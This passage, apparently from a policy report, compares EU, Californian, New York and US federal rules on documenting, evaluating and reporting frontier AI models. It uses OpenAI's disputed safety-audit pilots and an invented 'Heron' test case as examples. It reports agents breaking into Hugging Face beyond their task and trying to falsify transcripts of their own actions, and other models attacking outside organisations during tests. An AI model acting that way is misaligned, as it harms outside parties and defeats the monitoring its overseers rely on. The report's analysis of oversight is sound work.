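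Mowshowitz accepts much of this argument. He is glad that OpenAI voluntarily let in credible organisations, but insists that the pilots do not fulfil Altman's September pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented them as meeting its commitments under a separate agreement, the White House Accord, and did not mention the pledge. A small pilot is easier to defend as a first step if the company says when the next step will come and what access it will include. OpenAI and Transluce plan a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, but have not settled the details.

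As of 5 December, none of the four organisations appears to have published findings from its pilot, and Apollo was already in a public dispute with OpenAI. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo had said earlier that the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called Meinke's claim a mischaracterisation.

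Outsiders can't yet tell who is right. If Meinke's description is accurate, Apollo could examine whether that part of training rewarded subversion, but it could not establish that training as a whole did not reward it, or that no model had attempted subversion during internal use. Nightingale's researchers think Apollo might reach no definitive result. Apollo must list in its reports the questions it could not assess, so readers will eventually be able to compare that list with the four claims OpenAI announced in November.

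## What European and American law requires developers to document

No law required OpenAI to let embedded assessors into its offices, so it could decide how much they saw. EU and California law do require developers to document their models. In the EU, developers give the fullest account to a regulator in confidence, while California makes them publish a shorter one. Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's law requires outside evaluation, but a voluntary EU code requires it of developers that sign, with two exceptions.

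### The AI Act and its code of practice

The AI Act applies to companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU. These are models that can do many different tasks, such as GPT or Claude. Under *Annex XI* of the Act, every provider must document the model's intended tasks, architecture, training data, computing power and energy use. If a model poses systemic risk, the provider must also include its evaluation results and describe any "internal and/or external adversarial testing". Systemic risk is roughly the risk of widespread harm from the most capable models, and the Act presumes it when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

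Article 55 of the *EU AI Act* also requires providers of these models to test them for systemic risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The article doesn't specify who must do the testing. *Recital 114*, in the Act's preamble, mentions "internal or independent external testing" as appropriate, so a company could meet the duty using only its own staff.

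The details are in a code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, while Meta refused. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies can show in other ways that they comply with the Act. The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) states that signing isn't conclusive evidence of compliance.

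### The Model Documentation Form

The code includes the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, which any provider of a general-purpose model can use for its basic documentation. It has fields for details such as the model's size, licence, training data and intended uses. The recommended length is about 20 words for the architecture and 400 for the training process. The form has no field for dangerous-capability tests, safeguards on the deployed model or outside evaluation, so, like the 2019 model card, it is of little use to an auditor worried about misuse.

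One field is relevant to whether the deployed model is the one that was audited. In it, the provider gives any evidence it has of the model's authenticity, such as a hash if it distributes the model's files or a web address if it offers the model as a service. A hash identifies particular weights, but a web address doesn't because the provider can change the model behind it.

Companies that build products on the model receive the parts of the form meant for them. Under the European Commission's *Transparency Chapter*, the AI Office and national authorities receive their parts only if the AI Office requests them, and it may request only items strictly necessary for its work at the time. The code encourages providers to consider publishing the information but doesn't require them to. Providers of free and open-source models can be exempt from this documentation, unless the model poses systemic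 risk.

### The Safety and Security Model Report

The Safety and Security Model Report contains far more information about a model's dangers. A company that has signed the code must send the AI Office a report for each model with systemic risk, although one report can cover closely related models. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* specifies the report's contents.

The company must report all capability test results relevant to the risks. It must explain how it ran and scored each test, how it elicited the model's abilities, and how the scores compare with human scores. It must also provide at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if the AI Office asks.

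In the invented Heron case, 18 of the 50 hacking attempts had never properly begun. Five attempts chosen at random would include at least one of those 18 about 90 per cent of the time, so an official who read the transcripts would probably notice that something was wrong. The three attempts in which Heron nearly succeeded would be easier to miss, because the five would include any of them only 28 per cent of the time.

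The company must also describe "the reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which its case for accepting the risk would no longer hold. This requirement, together with those for the samples and the account of elicitation, covers much of the information that no company had even partly reported when Reed and colleagues graded three model reports from spring 2025.

The part on safeguards must describe every safety measure, its limitations and how well it withstands attack. The company must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from a fully elicited model, and explain how safeguards differ between the versions it offers. For Fable and Mythos, that comparison would be similar to the one missing from Anthropic's product page.

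The company attaches any available reports from its outside evaluators, explains why it chose those evaluators, and describes the access and other resources they had. Staufer and Yang's team had found very little about access or resources in published evaluation reports.

The AI Office receives the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, with no redactions except those required by national security law. If the office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days later, as long as it sends an interim version without delay. The interim version must give the company's reasons for accepting the risk but need not include the test results, so a dangerous model could be in use for three weeks before the office sees them.

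Companies generally have to update the report on their most capable models every six months, and sooner if something undermines the case for safety. The code lists new tools as one example of such a change. If adding a web browser materially changed what Heron could do, Heron's developer would have to reassess the risks and update the report before releasing the browser to customers. This requirement addresses configuration drift better than a system card that nobody revises, although the developer still judges whether a change is material.

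The public gets much less. A company publishes a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. It can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards if published. Readers can't tell how any particular test went unless the company chooses to include that.

### When the code requires an outside evaluator

Companies that sign the code must have qualified independent evaluators test each model with systemic risk, with two exceptions. One exception applies when a company has tried to find a suitable evaluator and failed, for example after a public call that stayed open for 20 business days. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

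The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error, and the company must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm. The company may disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially increase the risk. The new model can become the reference for the next one once it has gone through the company's full risk assessment and the AI Office has received its report. The definition doesn't expressly prevent a chain of small increases from adding up to a large one.

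The code calls for evaluators to have "adequate" access, which can include activations, gradients and a helpful-only version of the model. Charnock and colleagues proposed their three access levels because the code leaves much of this undefined. The code is more specific about time, describing at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests. METR and Apollo Research had at most half that time with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, though the developers may not have relied on those tests to satisfy the code.

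The rules for studying a model after release are stronger in some ways. Companies must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. They can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the agreed rules, or block publication for more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance because the findings would materially increase the risk. Anthropic's right to veto METR's October review had no such limit. The review covered internal models as well as a released one, so the code's rule may not have applied to all of it.

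### The Commission's powers and the first investigations

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand information. An auditor who works by invitation has none of these powers.

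Using them takes staff, and *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 people in July. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter had recommended a safety unit of 100, even though they assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have models with systemic risk. If ten companies file reports, 36 people amount to fewer than four per company, even with no one assigned to investigations.

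The first test of these powers concerns the incidents of summer 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic's models attacked three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as relayed in Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), reports that both companies voluntarily handed over documents. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the office's first requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

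Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could begin in December 2026 or slip to January (summarised in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission has confirmed only that it sent the requests and is assessing the replies.

It is unclear whether the Act covers the incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", and both companies were running tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The code supports a broad reading of the Act, since its signatories agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release. But a voluntary code can't extend the Act. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on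 sale in the EU when the attack happened, the exclusion would be easier to apply to OpenAI's internal model than to Sol.

*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google also disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a security test. If research is fully exempt from the EU's AI rules, the Commission would have little power over the stage at which these incidents occurred.

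### What California requires developers to publish

California's main law on the most capable models is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. *California SB 53* (2025) covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of the duties that matter to an auditor apply only to those companies that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

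Such a company must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, an AI system committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control.

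The framework explains how the company sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, protects its unreleased weights and manages risks from internal use. If the company makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. An outside auditor can therefore compare the company's conduct with a dated public promise and see when the company weakened that promise.

The company must also publish a transparency report, which can be part of a system card, by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A company could comply with the last requirement by disclosing that it used no evaluators. If it did use them, it doesn't have to state how long they had, what access they received or whether it could edit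 their findings, so a sentence such as "An outside laboratory found no serious hacking ability" might be enough.

SB 53 allows redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The company must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. No outsider routinely checks whether the reason is good, but a later investigator could compare the unredacted text with the published version.

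The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. In a case like Heron's, a developer that knew 18 of its 50 attempts were void would struggle to defend the published figure as a good-faith summary. A developer that hadn't read its logs might have a better defence, so the exception could discourage developers from checking them.

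Only the state's Attorney General can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. For a company that barely meets the revenue threshold, that is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. The EU's limit is 3 per cent of turnover, so a company with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million.

### Was the Hugging Face breach a critical safety incident?

California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The public facts about Hugging Face fit the law's four kinds of incident as follows.

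| Kind of incident | Does the breach fit? |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, resulting in death or injury | No; nobody has reported a death or injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | Probably not; the agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight, but the known harm is far below the law's scale |
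| The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | No, for the same reason as the first |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour | Possibly |

Only the fourth category has a serious chance of applying. The agents tried to falsify the transcripts of their own actions and sometimes succeeded, and OpenAI relies on such records to see what its agents do. The exception for evaluations probably doesn't help the company, because ExploitGym was designed to test whether agents could exploit software flaws, not whether they would deceive OpenAI.

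It is harder to say whether the behaviour showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI could argue that the falsification was small in scale and that the agents were mainly trying to find out how a scoring program worked. But hundreds of agents had knowingly gone beyond their task and attacked an outside company. A cautious developer would report such an event, but under this wording a developer could reasonably argue that it did not have to.

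The EU code is much clearer. It lists "a serious cybersecurity breach", including cyberattacks. The first report is due within five days of the company learning that its model was involved, and a final report with a root cause analysis is due within 60 days of the incident being resolved. If the Act covers models under test, the breach would be easy to classify under the EU code, but its classification under California law would be doubtful.

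Members of the public can also report incidents to California's office, so Hugging Face could have filed a report itself. An outsider could not check the office's files to see whether OpenAI had filed one, because incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027, the office will publish only an annual summary without names.

### How California is carrying out the law

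*Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is a guide to putting SB 53 into practice. Scott Singer led the work. The report discloses that some contributors have since joined organisations with a direct interest in the subject, including a writer who went to Anthropic, another who went to the Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser who went to OpenAI.

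Because companies know most about their models, California's law trusts them to design their own safety practices and publish evidence, while government bodies check the claims. According to Singer and colleagues, important choices about those checks were still open a year after the law passed, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should sort through incident reports. They also think California needs to strengthen its evaluation capacity and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The Hugging Face breach was difficult to classify, which is a good argument for the second recommendation.

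*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that California has no systematic way to check compliance with SB 53 and will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The law's text largely supports this. The Office of Emergency Services receives reports and reviews incidents, but it has no right under SB 53 to test a model or read a developer's logs.

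Large developers must also send the office a summary of their assessments of the risks from using their own models internally, normally every three months. These summaries would interest an auditor, since the Hugging Face attack happened inside a company's testing programme, but they are confidential. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warns that the summaries could become a formality unless the office analyses them and shares what it learns. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* is more hopeful about the approach, which it sees as a way to gather evidence for later rules without halting the technology's development.

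SB 53 protects developers' employees who work on serious safety risks from retaliation by their employer if they report a danger to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It doesn't cover reports to outside assessors, so an engineer at OpenAI who told Apollo's team about a danger would have to look for protection in another law.

### New York's law and the proposals in Congress

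According to the Carnegie report, SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. The version of New York's RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to when she signed it in December 2025 gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to assess large developers. With enough staff and access, that office could do some of the checking that critics say is missing in California.

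Congress has not passed a comparable federal law. "The strongest AI bills yet", from the news outlet Transformer (December 2026), describes three proposals, none of which was law in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so evaluators would have no fixed legal standard to compare their results with. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which would give the regulator leverage to ask for missing evidence.

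The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would go furthest by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. They would be there by law rather than under an agreement negotiated by the company, but the value of their work would still depend on what they could see and publish. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to take effect, so even if it passes, companies will keep setting the terms for embedded assessors for some time.

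### Testing for governments

The US government already tests some models before release, under rules the public can't read. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework for this testing and made the process for measuring advanced hacking ability classified. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported in August that only participating companies would receive the framework's details. Axios expected the framework to give the government access to models up to 30 days before release and to set rules on confidentiality and security. The full 30 days would give testers about 21 working days, roughly what the EU code recommends.

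In September, organisations on the left and right asked for the framework to be released. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government had declined to give key documents to the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, despite an agreement that followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit.

There is good reason to classify the details of hacking tests, but there seems to be much less reason to keep secret which companies take part, how long testers have and what happens when a model does badly. Without those facts, an auditor would learn almost nothing from a system card's statement that the government had tested a model.

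It is also debatable how voluntary the arrangement is. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but in June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for several weeks. "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

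Developers can more easily refuse a foreign government. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported on 9 September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to UK AISI. Anthropic was free to refuse because UK AISI has no regulation to enforce. Some people in Britain feared that the US government would become the only one to review frontier models. Also on 9 September, Anthropic promised to give "wide-ranging access" to an organisation that had reviewed the incidents at OpenAI.

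UK AISI's tests of Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra both produced worrying results. If the institute tests fewer models, readers lose a source of findings that developers may not look for themselves, and another evaluator might not fully replace it. Disclosures under SB 53 wouldn't necessarily show that this had happened, because a company must report how far evaluators were involved but not which ones it turned away.

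### Confidential and public reporting compared

The two kinds of report help different people check different things. The table applies both kinds to Heron, assuming that its developer has signed the EU code and is large enough for all of SB 53 to apply.

| Question about Heron | AI Office, from the confidential Model Report | Independent auditor, from the documents SB 53 makes public |
|---|---|---|
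| Did all 50 attempts really start? | Can read five random transcripts and ask for more | Can't tell from a summary |
| Did testers give the model good tools and enough time? | Can read how the developer elicited its abilities | Only if the developer includes it |
| Does the large customer's copy have weaker safeguards? | Should find the difference described | May see general restrictions on use |
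| Has the developer weakened its own safety rules? | Can read a log of changes | Can compare the published versions and reasons |
| Did an outside evaluator have enough access? | Should find the access described | Learns only how far evaluators were involved |

The strongest argument for confidential reporting is that it lets a regulator see evidence that nobody should publish, such as the full record of a nearly successful attack. Developers may also describe near misses in more detail if competitors and plaintiffs won't see the reports. The code encourages this by stating that reporting a serious incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing.

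But confidential evidence protects the public only if someone competent reads it. A 36-person unit could easily miss a misconfigured test in one of dozens of long reports. Outsiders could not catch the mistake, or tell whether the office had found a problem and decided not to act. An auditor hired by a customer gains very little from the Model Report unless the developer shares it, although the auditor at least knows it exists and can ask for it by name.

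Public reporting reaches many more readers. Reed et al. and the Simula researchers found weaknesses in developers' reports without anyone's permission. A public statement also reaches the company's own employees, some of whom will know if it is false. These benefits are greatest for promises, methods and overall results, which can usually be published safely.

Public reporting is weak because companies write for an audience that includes customers, investors and rivals. The public version of Anthropic's August risk report was more reassuring than the private version, and readers learned this only because METR had seen the private one.

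The EU's AI Office can make the same comparison for every company that signs the code, since it receives the full Model Report and can read any summary the company publishes. Its confidentiality duties restrict what it can reveal, but a short statement that a summary fairly reflects the full report, or that it omits something important about safeguards, would disclose no trade secret and give attackers no useful detail. The code doesn't require the office to publish such a statement.
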